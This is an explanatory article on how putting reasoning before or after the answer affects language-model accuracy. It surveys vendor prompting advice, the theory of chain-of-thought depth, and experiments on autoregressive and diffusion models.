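# Reasoning before conclusions: how the order of a prompt and its answer affects language models

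## What order means in a prompt, and how a model writes its answer

A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives a language model, and the model's reply is a continuation of that text. Companies that sell language models advise prompt writers to have the model list the relevant facts first, then analyse them, and state its conclusion last. The usual justification is that most language models write a reply piece by piece from left to right and can't go back, so a conclusion at the top can't draw on reasoning further down. Researchers have tested this advice in many settings since 2022, with mixed results.

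The most emphatic version comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2024 it published the template that its own software uses to write prompts. A model following the template turns a user's short description of a task into a full prompt. Under the heading "Reasoning Before Conclusions", OpenAI writes that conclusions, classifications and results "should ALWAYS appear last", and adds, "NEVER START EXAMPLES WITH CONCLUSIONS!" If the user's examples put the explanation after the answer, the model must reverse the order. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its meta-prompt for prompt optimization* reprinted the original, which ran on the model GPT-4o, and *Prompt Generation & Meta-Prompting* (2024), a web page dated 11 October, has the same text.

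OpenAI follows the rule in its own tool. When a user wants to edit an existing prompt, a variant of the template makes the model start with a section of reasoning that covers, among other things, whether the prompt puts its chain of thought before or after the conclusion. Software then removes that section from the result. OpenAI's *Prompt generation* still offers both templates, and its sample code now calls GPT-5.6, a 2026 model.

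For tasks on long documents, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends asking the company's Claude models to quote the relevant parts before doing anything else. In the sample prompt for a physician's assistant, Claude first quotes passages from the patient's records that bear on the symptoms, then uses those quotes to list information that would help the doctor reach a diagnosis.

Vendor guidance has changed considerably since 2024, mostly because of reasoning models. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before its visible reply. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it advised users to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. VentureBeat quoted the company's warning that such techniques "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it." OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, now among the company's legacy pages, explains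 that these models already reason internally, so asking them to think step by step is unnecessary. OpenAI was therefore publishing opposite-sounding instructions for reasoning models and for its other models.

By 2026 the newer advice had become general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that prompts written for earlier models tend to spell out too much of the procedure, because those models were more likely to go wrong without it. OpenAI's notes on the same model advise against step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. In July 2026 The Decoder covered OpenAI's guide for everyday users in *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*. The guide recommends leading with the result, which means that users should open a request by describing the result they want. This advice does not address whether the model should write its answer before thinking.

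OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide current in December 2026, has developers set the amount of reasoning with a parameter, starting at "medium". One of its sample prompts asks for the key points "up front" in the visible reply. This only partly reverses the 2024 template, because any hidden reasoning still comes before the visible reply. Anthropic has made a similar change to its advice on reasoning but kept its advice on quotes. It now describes a written request for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback for when the built-in thinking is off, and warns that several of its newest models might decline a prompt that asks them to write their reasoning out.

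### Three kinds of order

These pieces of advice cover several different things, and evidence for one of them needn't carry over to another.

Most people take "order" to mean whether the reasoning or the answer comes first. An output is reasoning-first if the model writes its reasoning before the answer, and answer-first if it writes the answer before any reasoning or explanation. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it, whether or not an explanation follows. Developers sometimes set this order unintentionally through structured output, which forces a reply into named fields, usually in a format called JSON, so that software can read it. If the field for the verdict comes before the field for the explanation, the reply is answer-first.

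Anthropic's advice about quotes concerns the order of extraction and analysis. Extraction means copying or listing the relevant facts from the input before analysing them. A reply can skip extraction and still be reasoning-first, because the model may start arguing at once and pick up facts as it needs them.

Order also matters inside worked examples. A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples before the real question, and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes how the model picks up the pattern from them. That pattern includes whether the answer or the reasoning comes first, which is why the 2024 template has the model rearrange a user's examples. A model can also pick up more from an example than its author intended, including the answer itself.

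### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all well-known models are autoregressive, meaning they write tokens from left to right, each depending only on the text before it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how this works in a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. The network turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. These lists pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position take in information from itself and earlier positions, while a mask blocks later ones. The network then computes a probability for every possible next token from the numbers at the last position, and the software picks one. The software adds that token to the text and repeats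 the procedure on the longer text.

In symbols, the probability of a text x with L tokens is a product of L factors:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_L | everything before it)

The bar means "given". Each factor depends only on earlier tokens, so what comes after a token can't influence it. The model can contradict an earlier token, but in ordinary use it can't erase it.

An example from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shows why this matters. A chain of thought, in their usage, is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes out on the way to an answer. Their problem is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? After a solved example that gave only the bare answer, the model wrote 27. After the same example with its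 steps spelled out, the model wrote steps of its own and arrived at 9, which is right. (No sum or difference of 23, 20 and 6 gives 27, so it has the look of a guess.)

Here is the position of the model at the moment it has to write the number in its final answer.

| | Reasoning-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Text available | The question, "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9" | The question |
| Work left for this token | Copy the 9 | Subtract 20 from 23, keep the 3 internally, add 6 |
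| Effect of any later explanation on this token | None | None |

In the reasoning-first reply, the model spreads the arithmetic over several tokens. It has to do one subtraction to write the 3 and, with the 3 already in the text, one addition to write the 9. It then copies the 9 as its final answer. In the answer-first reply, the model has to do both operations inside the network before it writes anything. If it then explains itself, the explanation may arrive at 9, but by then the 27 is part of the text and every later token depends on it.

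No current model would get the problem about 23 apples wrong, but problems get harder as they require more steps, as Wei and colleagues found. On their hardest set of word problems, written reasoning more than doubled the largest models' accuracy, while on problems that needed a single operation it helped very little or made results slightly worse. It also didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The benefit disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer. That experiment became the starting point for later work on order.

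### Guessing the result of unwritten reasoning

There is a formula for the difference between the two orders. Call the question q, the answer a, and any piece of reasoning that the model might write r. Then

p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

where Σᵣ means a sum over every possible r. To get the probability of an answer, take each possible piece of reasoning, multiply the chance that the model writes it by the chance that it then gives this answer, and add everything up.

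Suppose a model writes correct steps for the apple problem 80% of the time and then answers 9 in 99% of those cases. In the other 20%, it writes faulty steps but still answers 9 by luck in 5% of those cases. The probability of a right answer is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 80%. A reasoning-first model never has to calculate this sum, because it draws one r by writing it and then bases its answer on it. An answer-first model would have to do the equivalent of the whole sum internally before writing its first word, so it must guess the result of reasoning it has not written.

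The guess may not match the sum. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the same formula and note that the probability on the left differs from the one a model assigns when it answers without thinking. For an ideal predictor, the two would agree by the ordinary rules of probability. A trained network only approximates such a predictor, and its direct answer can be better or worse than the answer it reaches through written reasoning.

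According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), writing the reasoning before the answer is useful when the direct answer is harder to model than each of two parts, the reasoning given the question and the answer given the question and the reasoning. Multi-step arithmetic fits that description well, but recalling the capital of France doesn't, because the model either has the fact or lacks it and there is no intermediate result to write down. If the reasoning is poor, as with the small models of 2022, writing it first makes answers worse.

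### Models that don't write from left to right

If left-to-right writing is the cause, an answer-first format should do less harm to a model that writes in another order. A masked diffusion model is one example. It begins with a reply of all blanks and fills them in over many passes, normally starting with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence, wherever they appear.

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared autoregressive and diffusion models on GSM8K, about 8,500 school-level math word problems, and MATH-500, 500 harder problems from math competitions. (Much of the other research on order also uses MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics.) They asked each model to give its reasoning before its answer, and also to give its answer first. Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it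 had to answer first, while LLaDA, a diffusion model, lost at most 14%.

Those are relative losses. If accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, the relative loss is 67%, but the loss in percentage points (the difference between the two percentages) is 40. Papers on this subject use both measures, and the relative one looks bigger.

Yu and colleagues also built their own test, in which the model has to find numbers in a cluttered text and put them into a formula. For a simple addition, LLaDA fixed the answer after about 10 of its 256 passes. For the most complicated formula, it fixed the answer at about pass 203, when much of the reasoning below was already in place. When the researchers forced the same model to work from left to right, it fixed that answer at about pass 13. Even with the delay, LLaDA got almost none of the most complicated problems right. The diffusion design doesn't guarantee stability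 either. Dream, a diffusion model built from the weights of an autoregressive one, lost 46% on GSM8K.

A later paper, *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), documents cases where diffusion models fix the final answer before the reasoning printed above it. In the paper's controlled multiple-choice task, all three models did better when the answer token was held back for a while than when a reasoning token was held back for just as long. Together, the two papers suggest that the answer's position on the page matters less than how much reasoning exists when the model commits to it, though the two always coincide in an autoregressive model.

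### Why written steps add computing power

A second argument for reasoning first concerns how much computation a model can do before it answers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer uses the results of the one below, so the number of layers limits how many operations the network can do in sequence to produce a single token. A longer prompt adds more parallel computation but no more layers. If the steps of a calculation depend on each other, as in a long chain of bracketed additions and multiplications, a long enough calculation will need more consecutive steps than there are layers.

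A model can get around this by writing out intermediate results. Each result goes back in at the bottom layer as input, and the next token is computed using all the layers again. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

They proved that a transformer with any fixed number of layers can't always evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations if it must answer directly. Even if its width may grow as any polynomial of the problem's size (the square, say, or the tenth power), there will be a size at which it can't get every problem right. They also proved that a small transformer of constant size can solve both kinds of problem if it may write out the steps, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the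 equations. The first result assumes that a certain class of very shallow circuits, TC⁰, can't do everything that a class of slightly deeper ones, NC¹, can do, which complexity theorists generally accept.

Feng and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on these two tasks and two others, with a million practice problems for each data set. Three-layer models were almost perfectly accurate on every task when the training data included the steps. Without the steps, models with up to five layers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy.

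Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the problems a transformer can solve by writing out steps depend on how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input.

| Steps written before the answer | What some transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰; it can't simulate every finite-state machine (a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols) |
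| About log n | Slightly more at best; it still can't tell in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Every finite-state machine |
| Any polynomial of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the upper two rows again depend on standard assumptions of complexity theory. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n (base 2) is about 10, so the difference between the second and third rows is roughly that between a short remark and a full working-out. If a model explains its answer only afterwards, the top row applies however long the explanation is, because the model has written no steps when it answers.

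These theorems support only limited conclusions about real models. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal say this doesn't directly imply that training will find them. Their construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. The negative results concern problems that grow without limit, and a large model may have more than enough layers for the problems people give it. It has enough for two operations on a handful of apples. Feng and colleagues add that their theory doesn't explain how a particular prompt triggers step-by-step reasoning.

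The theorems also don't establish that a trained model uses the steps it writes. Its answer may already be fixed before the first step, in which case the text is post-hoc reasoning, a justification for a conclusion already reached, even though it appears before the answer. The steps also don't have to be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that run their layers repeatedly without writing anything, and cites a proof that this looping can reproduce any deterministic calculation done by chain of thought in the same number of rounds. The theory depends on consecutive computation before the answer, and written reasoning is one way to get it.

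The argument about depth is much weaker for extraction, because copying a sentence out of a document produces no intermediate result, and attention could already reach that sentence in its original place. Anthropic explains its own advice differently, saying that quoting helps Claude focus on the relevant content and ignore the rest. This is a claim about distraction, which has to be tested on documents because theorems about circuits can't confirm it.

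## Moving the reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that worked examples with written steps made large models better at math word problems, but the reason wasn't obvious. Compared with an example without steps, such an example also contains an equation, leads the model to write a longer reply, and gives it more text about the subject, which might help it draw on useful knowledge. Any of these differences could have produced the benefit, even if the order of reasoning and answer didn't matter.

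The researchers tested each explanation by changing the examples. Each prompt showed eight solved problems, written by hand, and then a new one. In one variant, each example gave only the equation before the answer. In another, it gave a row of dots, one for each character of the equation, so that the model would do extra computation while producing only meaningless tokens. The variant most relevant to order kept the full reasoning but put it after the answer. If seeing such reasoning were enough to activate the right knowledge, this variant should have worked about as well as the usual order.

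These are the GSM8K results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

| What the examples contained | Explanation under test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None (baseline) | 6.5% |
| Equation, then answer | The model only needs an equation to evaluate | 5.4% |
| Dots, then answer | The model only needs more computation | 6.4% |
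| Answer, then reasoning | The model only needs a reminder of what it knows | 6.1% |
| Reasoning, then answer | None (the usual method) | 14.3% |

So the answer-first version did about as well as no reasoning at all. Wei and colleagues ran each version with the examples in five orders, and the standard deviation of the scores was never above 0.4 points, so the gap between 6.1% and 14.3% is unlikely to be due to chance.

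LaMDA copies the format of its examples, so when they put the answer first, its own explanation comes too late to change the answer. The reasoning could then only have helped through the eight solutions in the prompt. Those evidently helped very little, so LaMDA had to write its own reasoning before the answer to benefit.

The equation-only version failed on GSM8K because the problems are hard to translate directly into an equation. In one problem, Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and scores 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", using minutes in place of points. It also got the arithmetic wrong, since the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When it wrote sentences first, LaMDA worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total. Equations did help on MAWPS, which has many easier problems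 that take only one or two steps. They raised the score there from 43.2% to 50.1%, about half the benefit of full reasoning.

The result for dots is consistent with the theory that written steps add computing power. Dots carry no intermediate results, so, like a longer prompt, they add parallel computation but no consecutive steps. LaMDA also wasn't trained to use dots this way, so the experiment can't show what a model with such training would do.

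A gap of 8 points on a test where the model fails six times out of seven is weak evidence for a general rule, but the other tasks provide stronger evidence. In one, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say which side is up at the end. LaMDA got 99.6% right with reasoning first, 50.2% with the answer first and 49.0% with no reasoning. The last two scores are no better than guessing. When it had to join the last letters of two words, it scored 77.5% with reasoning first, 5.8% with no reasoning and zero with the answer first. On the three other sets of math problems in this comparison, the answer-first score was always within 1.5 points of the score with no reasoning.

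Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in almost all of them. They warned that models more often reached the right answer through bad reasoning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The order of the reasoning and the answer probably matters less on those tasks.

### Reading tasks, where neither order won

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two orders on questions about short texts. They called them explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. They used three tasks, with 250 test questions each:

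- In a synthetic task, the model reads invented facts about people ("Danielle is a student", "Mary hangs out with Danielle") and has to find out, for example, who hangs out with a student.
- In a harder version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, the text also includes two misleading paragraphs.
- In E-SNLI, the model decides whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither. If a woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler, it doesn't follow that she is his grandmother.

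The models were Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy with the reasoning first, then with the answer first.

| Model | Invented facts | HotpotQA | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 29.6 / 40.2 | 52.6 / 43.3 | 39.3 / 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 47.1 / 51.3 | 54.1 / 48.7 | 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 58.5 / 53.6 | 58.2 / 51.5 | 41.8 / 59.4 |
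| text-davinci-002 | 86.9 / 81.1 | 82.4 / 77.2 | 75.6 / 69.4 |

Reasoning first did better in seven of the 12 comparisons and worse in five. Ye and Durrett concluded that there was "no single winner" and that the better order depends on the task. The largest gap in the table goes against the usual advice to reason first, as InstructGPT scored almost 18 points lower on E-SNLI when it explained before answering.

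Several of the smaller gaps probably mean little, because scores varied a lot when the researchers repeated each test with different sets of worked examples. OPT's two scores on E-SNLI, for instance, differ by 4 points, but its reasoning-first score had a standard deviation of almost 8. Even text-davinci-002's 5-point advantage on HotpotQA is about as large as the variation between sets of examples.

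As with LaMDA, though, answer-first examples usually did about as well as examples without explanations, with scores within 3 points of each other in nine of the 12 cases. The biggest exception was text-davinci-002 on the invented facts, where answer-first examples raised accuracy from 72.0% to 81.1%. The model still wrote its own explanation after its answer, too late to affect it, so the improvement must have come from the explanations in the prompt. Worked solutions in the prompt evidently help some models, even though they did nothing for LaMDA.

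Explaining first may make a model worse because, as Ye and Durrett found when they checked the explanations, models often get the facts wrong or fail to draw the obvious conclusion from them. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT correctly wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but then answered Atzerodt. On the invented facts, 73% of its reasoning-first explanations matched the text and 65% supported the answer that followed. With the answer first, only 52% matched the text but 95% supported the answer. InstructGPT nearly always justified the answer it had already given, but it made up the facts about half the time.

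That makes an answer-first explanation a poor justification for an answer, but quite a good way to detect a wrong one. On the invented facts, an explanation that didn't match the text almost always came with a wrong answer. The researchers therefore went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers until they found one whose explanation matched the text, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. This method only works if software can check the explanation against the source, which was easy here because every explanation consisted of two sentences that had to appear word for word in the text.

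The strongest model, text-davinci-002, did better with reasoning first on all three tasks, by 5 to 6 points. Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw conclusions from this model because OpenAI hadn't published how it differed from InstructGPT. Order may start to matter once a model can reason well enough, which would be consistent with the failure of small models to benefit from written steps.

Newer models have also produced mixed results, at least on images. *CausalSpatial* (2026), a test of reasoning about objects in pictures, includes a variant in which models answer before they explain. This didn't consistently improve their scores, and the researchers attribute many of the errors to models misreading the picture, which neither order can fix. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three questions that a model got right when it answered first and wrong when it reasoned first, although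 it perceived the relevant details both times. In one case, the model reasoned that an orange part attached to a metal pitcher wasn't a separate object, and so rejected a true statement. These examples were hand-picked, so they illustrate how reasoning can lead a model away from a correct answer but can't establish how often this happens.

### Filling in blanks

All of these experiments used models that write from left to right. To test whether that is the cause, Yu and colleagues included masked diffusion models in their comparison of the two orders.

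In training, such a model learns to predict hidden tokens in a text from the visible ones. The share of hidden tokens is random, from a few to nearly all. To write a reply, the model makes repeated passes over a series of blanks. On each pass, it predicts a token for every blank at once and can use the tokens on both sides. Only the prediction with the highest probability is kept, and the other positions stay blank for the next pass. In this study, the model filled 256 blanks in 256 passes, one per pass.

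People solve a Sudoku in a similar way. They fill in the squares they are sure of and use those to work out the others. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* reports that choosing the most confident blank first raised a diffusion model's accuracy on Sudoku from 7% to nearly 90%. It isn't clear that the freedom to choose the order helps in general. *The Flexibility Trap* presents evidence that it can limit diffusion models in math and coding, where they tend to skip the uncertain tokens. *Scheduling Thoughts* describes a method for training a model to choose a better order.

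With an answer-first prompt, the software will keep picking tokens other than the answer until the network gives one answer a high probability, and those tokens may include the reasoning that was supposed to come after the answer.

Yu and colleagues built ReasonOrderQA to observe this effect. Each of its 1,000 problems gives a formula and a passage of about 1,000 tokens. The model must find three or four numbers hidden in the passage, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42", and apply the formula to them. The reasoning-first prompt asks for a list of the numbers, then the reasoning, then the answer. The answer-first prompt reverses this order, so both the reasoning and the list of numbers move after the answer.

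The results for Qwen and LLaDA include a run in which LLaDA had to fill its blanks strictly from left to right.

| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first | Loss in percentage points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 | 68% |
| LLaDA, most confident token first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 | 17% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 | 26% |

Dream lost about 16 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may have kept some dependence on order from its autoregressive parent.

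In the last row of the table, LLaDA had to write from left to right, and it lost only 5 points more than before, roughly a tenth of the difference between the two models. If writing order were the whole explanation, it should have lost about as much as Qwen. The comparison is imperfect because LLaDA's network still makes predictions for the whole reply on every pass. But LLaDA has written hardly any reasoning when it finalizes the answer, and it still gets 47% right, compared with 29% for Qwen. The two models also differ in their training, so LLaDA may just be better at answering these questions directly.

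LLaDA also gains little from reasoning, so moving the reasoning after the answer could hurt it less. Qwen with reasoning first still scored 17 points higher than the best diffusion method in the study, so it remains the best choice for anyone who is free to choose the order.

### Is it 67% or 67 points?

Yu and colleagues report that Qwen's largest loss was 67%, on GSM8K, and in their abstract they call this a relative drop. In their bar chart, however, 67 is the accuracy gained by reasoning before answering, which would make it percentage points. The two readings differ widely, and simple arithmetic can show which is correct.

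Qwen got about 23% of the GSM8K problems right when it gave the answer first. Its original score would have been about 70% (23 / 0.33) if it lost 67% of its accuracy, or about 90% if it lost 67 percentage points. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same model a score of 91.6% on GSM8K, which fits a loss of 67 points much better.

LLaDA's numbers also show that the chart uses percentage points, which the abstract mislabels. The chart gives LLaDA's drop on GSM8K as 2, while the text describes it as a relative drop of 4%. LLaDA scored about 55% with the answer first, and a fall from 57% to 55% is 2 points, or about 4% in relative terms.

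Qwen therefore lost about 67 percentage points on GSM8K, or roughly three quarters of its accuracy. On MATH-500 it lost 22 points, falling from about 37% to 15%. Dream lost 46 points on GSM8K and 11 on MATH-500. The abstract also gives 14% as LLaDA's largest relative loss, but the loss on ReasonOrderQA was 17%. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the harm to Qwen, the autoregressive model, was larger than the abstract suggests.

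### When the answer became final

The four difficulty levels of ReasonOrderQA use increasingly complicated formulas. For each level, Yu and colleagues recorded the average pass on which LLaDA fixed the last token of its answer in the answer-first format. The accuracies are approximate.

| Formula | Most confident token first | Left to right | Correct answers (most confident first) |
|---|---|---|---|
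| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 | over 95% |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 | 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 | 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 | 1% |

The delay depends entirely on the network's confidence. For the simple sums, it gave its predicted answer tokens an average probability of about 0.99, so the software accepted them almost immediately. For the hardest formula, the average was about 0.55, and nearly every other token looked like a safer choice.

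This only works if the network's confidence is low when its answer is unreliable. With X + Y − Z, its confidence was too high too early. LLaDA finalized those answers after about 13 passes, but its provisional list of the secret numbers wasn't close to complete until pass 49. Nearly half of the answers were wrong, and the later passes couldn't correct them. LLaDA also answered the simple sums long before it had the list, but got almost all of them right, presumably because it could find and add three small numbers without writing anything down.

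Late answers weren't better in general either. For (X + Y) × Z, LLaDA settled on its correct answers after about 30 passes on average, and on many of its wrong ones much later. This is probably because harder problems make answers both later and more likely to be wrong. These records can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of difficulty. That would take an experiment that changes the timing but keeps the problem the same.

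### Delaying only the answer

*Answer First, Reason Later* (August 2026) reports such an experiment and a count of early answers. In 16% of replies to 1,069 GSM8K problems, LLaDA-8B fixed its final answer before at least half of the reasoning above it. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", this rose to 25%, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

The researchers then made the model work roughly from left to right by letting it fill only blanks within 16 positions of the first remaining blank. With the step-by-step instruction in the prompt, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.2%. Without that instruction, the restriction corrected 60% of the errors in which the answer had come early, compared with 16% of the other errors. This suggests that answering early contributed to the errors, but the questions with early answers may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the restriction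 changed the timing of every token in the reply.

So they designed a test that changes the timing of a single token. They turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave the model a fixed layout: the word "Reasoning", 280 blanks, the words "Final answer" and one blank for the letter. Then they ran it in three ways:

- The model filled in the blanks freely.
- The software kept the answer blank closed until step 140, about halfway through.
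- The software closed one blank in the reasoning until step 140 instead. For each question, the researchers picked a token that the model would otherwise have fixed at almost the same moment as the answer.

Delaying the reasoning serves as a control. Without it, any improvement might come from disturbing the process early on, regardless of which token was delayed.

| Model | No delay | Delay in the reasoning | Delay of the answer |
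|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, while delaying a reasoning token made almost no difference. For LLaDA-8B, the advantage over the control was 2.5 points (16 of 640 questions), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 4.4 points. Dream gained 14 points, but it had far more errors to correct. Compared with no delay, delaying LLaDA-8B's answer changed 4.5% of its answers from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

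This experiment gives better evidence about cause than the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues and Ye and Durrett changed the examples that the model read, and Yu and colleagues changed the requested format and compared models with different training. Here the question, the model and the layout stay the same, and the software gives no hint about the right letter. The only difference is how much of its reasoning the model has written when it chooses. Choosing too early therefore lowers accuracy, at least in this setting.

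The two LLaDA models lost little accuracy. Without intervention, LLaDA-8B chose its answer letter within about the first 2% of the generation process and was still right 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network processes the whole question before it fills in anything, so an early answer isn't necessarily a guess.

The control also has a weakness, because it matches the timing of the two tokens but not their importance. An answer letter probably influences the surrounding text more than an ordinary word of reasoning does, so delaying some other influential token might have helped too. The reserved blank also meant that the models' answers were fixed unusually early. When Dream generated text freely on MATH-500, its answer was fixed about 42% of the way through, compared with less than 1% here, so the 14-point loss is a poor guide to how much it loses in ordinary use.

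Delaying the answer further doesn't keep improving accuracy. When the researchers varied how far ahead LLaDA-8B could fill in blanks on MATH-500, the timing of the answers changed but accuracy showed no clear trend. The 16-position limit improved accuracy by 9.3 points when the reply had 256 blanks, but by only 0.4 points when it had 1,024, because at that length the model already did most of its reasoning before the answer.

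Nobody can run quite the same test on an autoregressive model, because it can't leave the answer blank while it writes the text that follows.

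## Models made to answer at once

An experimenter can make an autoregressive model answer without reasoning first by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply, letting the model continue from there, and stopping it a few tokens later. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues used this method in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (November 2026) to measure how much recent models gain from reasoning before they answer.

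Each model answered the same questions in three conditions:

- For a chain of thought, the prompt included the sentence "Let's think step by step."
- For a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working. The model could still write up to 1,024 tokens.
- For a forced answer, the prompt was the same as for a requested answer, but the software began the model's reply with the code that opens a box around a result in mathematical text. The model could then add at most 16 tokens.

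In one question, the task is to find the number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The right answer is 3/2. When the prompt requested only the answer, a Qwen model wrote 84 tokens, including an explanation of reciprocals, and put 3/2 in the box. When it had to continue from an answer box that was already open, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is the right calculation but not the right answer. With a chain of thought, it wrote 218 tokens and answered 3/2 again.

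A model's gain from chain of thought is its accuracy with written reasoning minus its accuracy when it answers directly. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons of this kind and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model could still write out its reasoning. When a model does this, the comparison understates the gain from chain of thought.

### Reasoning in the control group

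The main panel consisted of 29 open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) with up to 35 billion parameters. The experiment was repeated on six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, the commercial flagship of the Chinese company Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off.

The researchers used four sets of questions: GSM8K; the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers; BIG-Bench Hard, which tests logic and language; and HotpotQA. They ran HotpotQA only after analysing the others, to see whether their findings would hold up. They allowed 64 tokens for a forced answer on HotpotQA because its answers can be long names. Small changes in wording can affect accuracy, so they ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results.

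A requested answer counted as long if it had more than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, the panel's requested answers were long 43% of the time on both sets of math problems and 32% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. A stricter prompt, "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances", still produced long answers a third of the time.

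A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. Another language model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for steps that weren't already in the question, such as a calculation or a deduction. It found them in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long answers just added text, for example by restating the question. By this count, the models reasoned in a little over a quarter of their requested answers to math problems.

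*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with built-in thinking off or at its lowest setting. The behaviour depended heavily on the type of question. This table shows how often the visible reply contained explicit reasoning.

| Type of question | Thinking off, no further instruction | Thinking off, prompt forbids reasoning |
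|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended math | 99.7% | 62% |

The difference isn't only due to the subject. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same multiple-choice math questions so that Qwen3-32B had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, visible reasoning fell from 87% to 37%. Similarly, according to Google's *Thinking*, two older Google models may still produce "reasoning-style text" with their thinking budget set to zero.

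### What the reasoning is worth

On the MATH-500 questions that drew long requested answers, models got only 17.7% right when forced to answer at once, compared with 38.0% with the long requested answer and 46.9% with a chain of thought. When the requested answer was short, it was right about as often as a forced one (24.3% and 27.9%).

Comparing long and short answers can mislead, because models wrote more on harder questions. The researchers therefore changed only the sentence that asked for the final answer, which changed how often each model reasoned. The share of long answers varied by at least 20 points across four wordings for 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. In every one of these models, accuracy rose with the share of long answers, while accuracy on forced answers hardly changed. This is good evidence that the extra text helped, since each model answered the same questions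 throughout.

Qwen4-Max was the most accurate model on both sets of math problems in all three conditions, and it often reasoned when the prompt asked it not to. On the full set of 398 MATH-500 problems, 79% of its requested answers were long. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over forced ones (12.5 to 19.5). These are its results on a sample of 100 questions from each set.

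| Questions | Requested answer | Forced answer | Chain of thought | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
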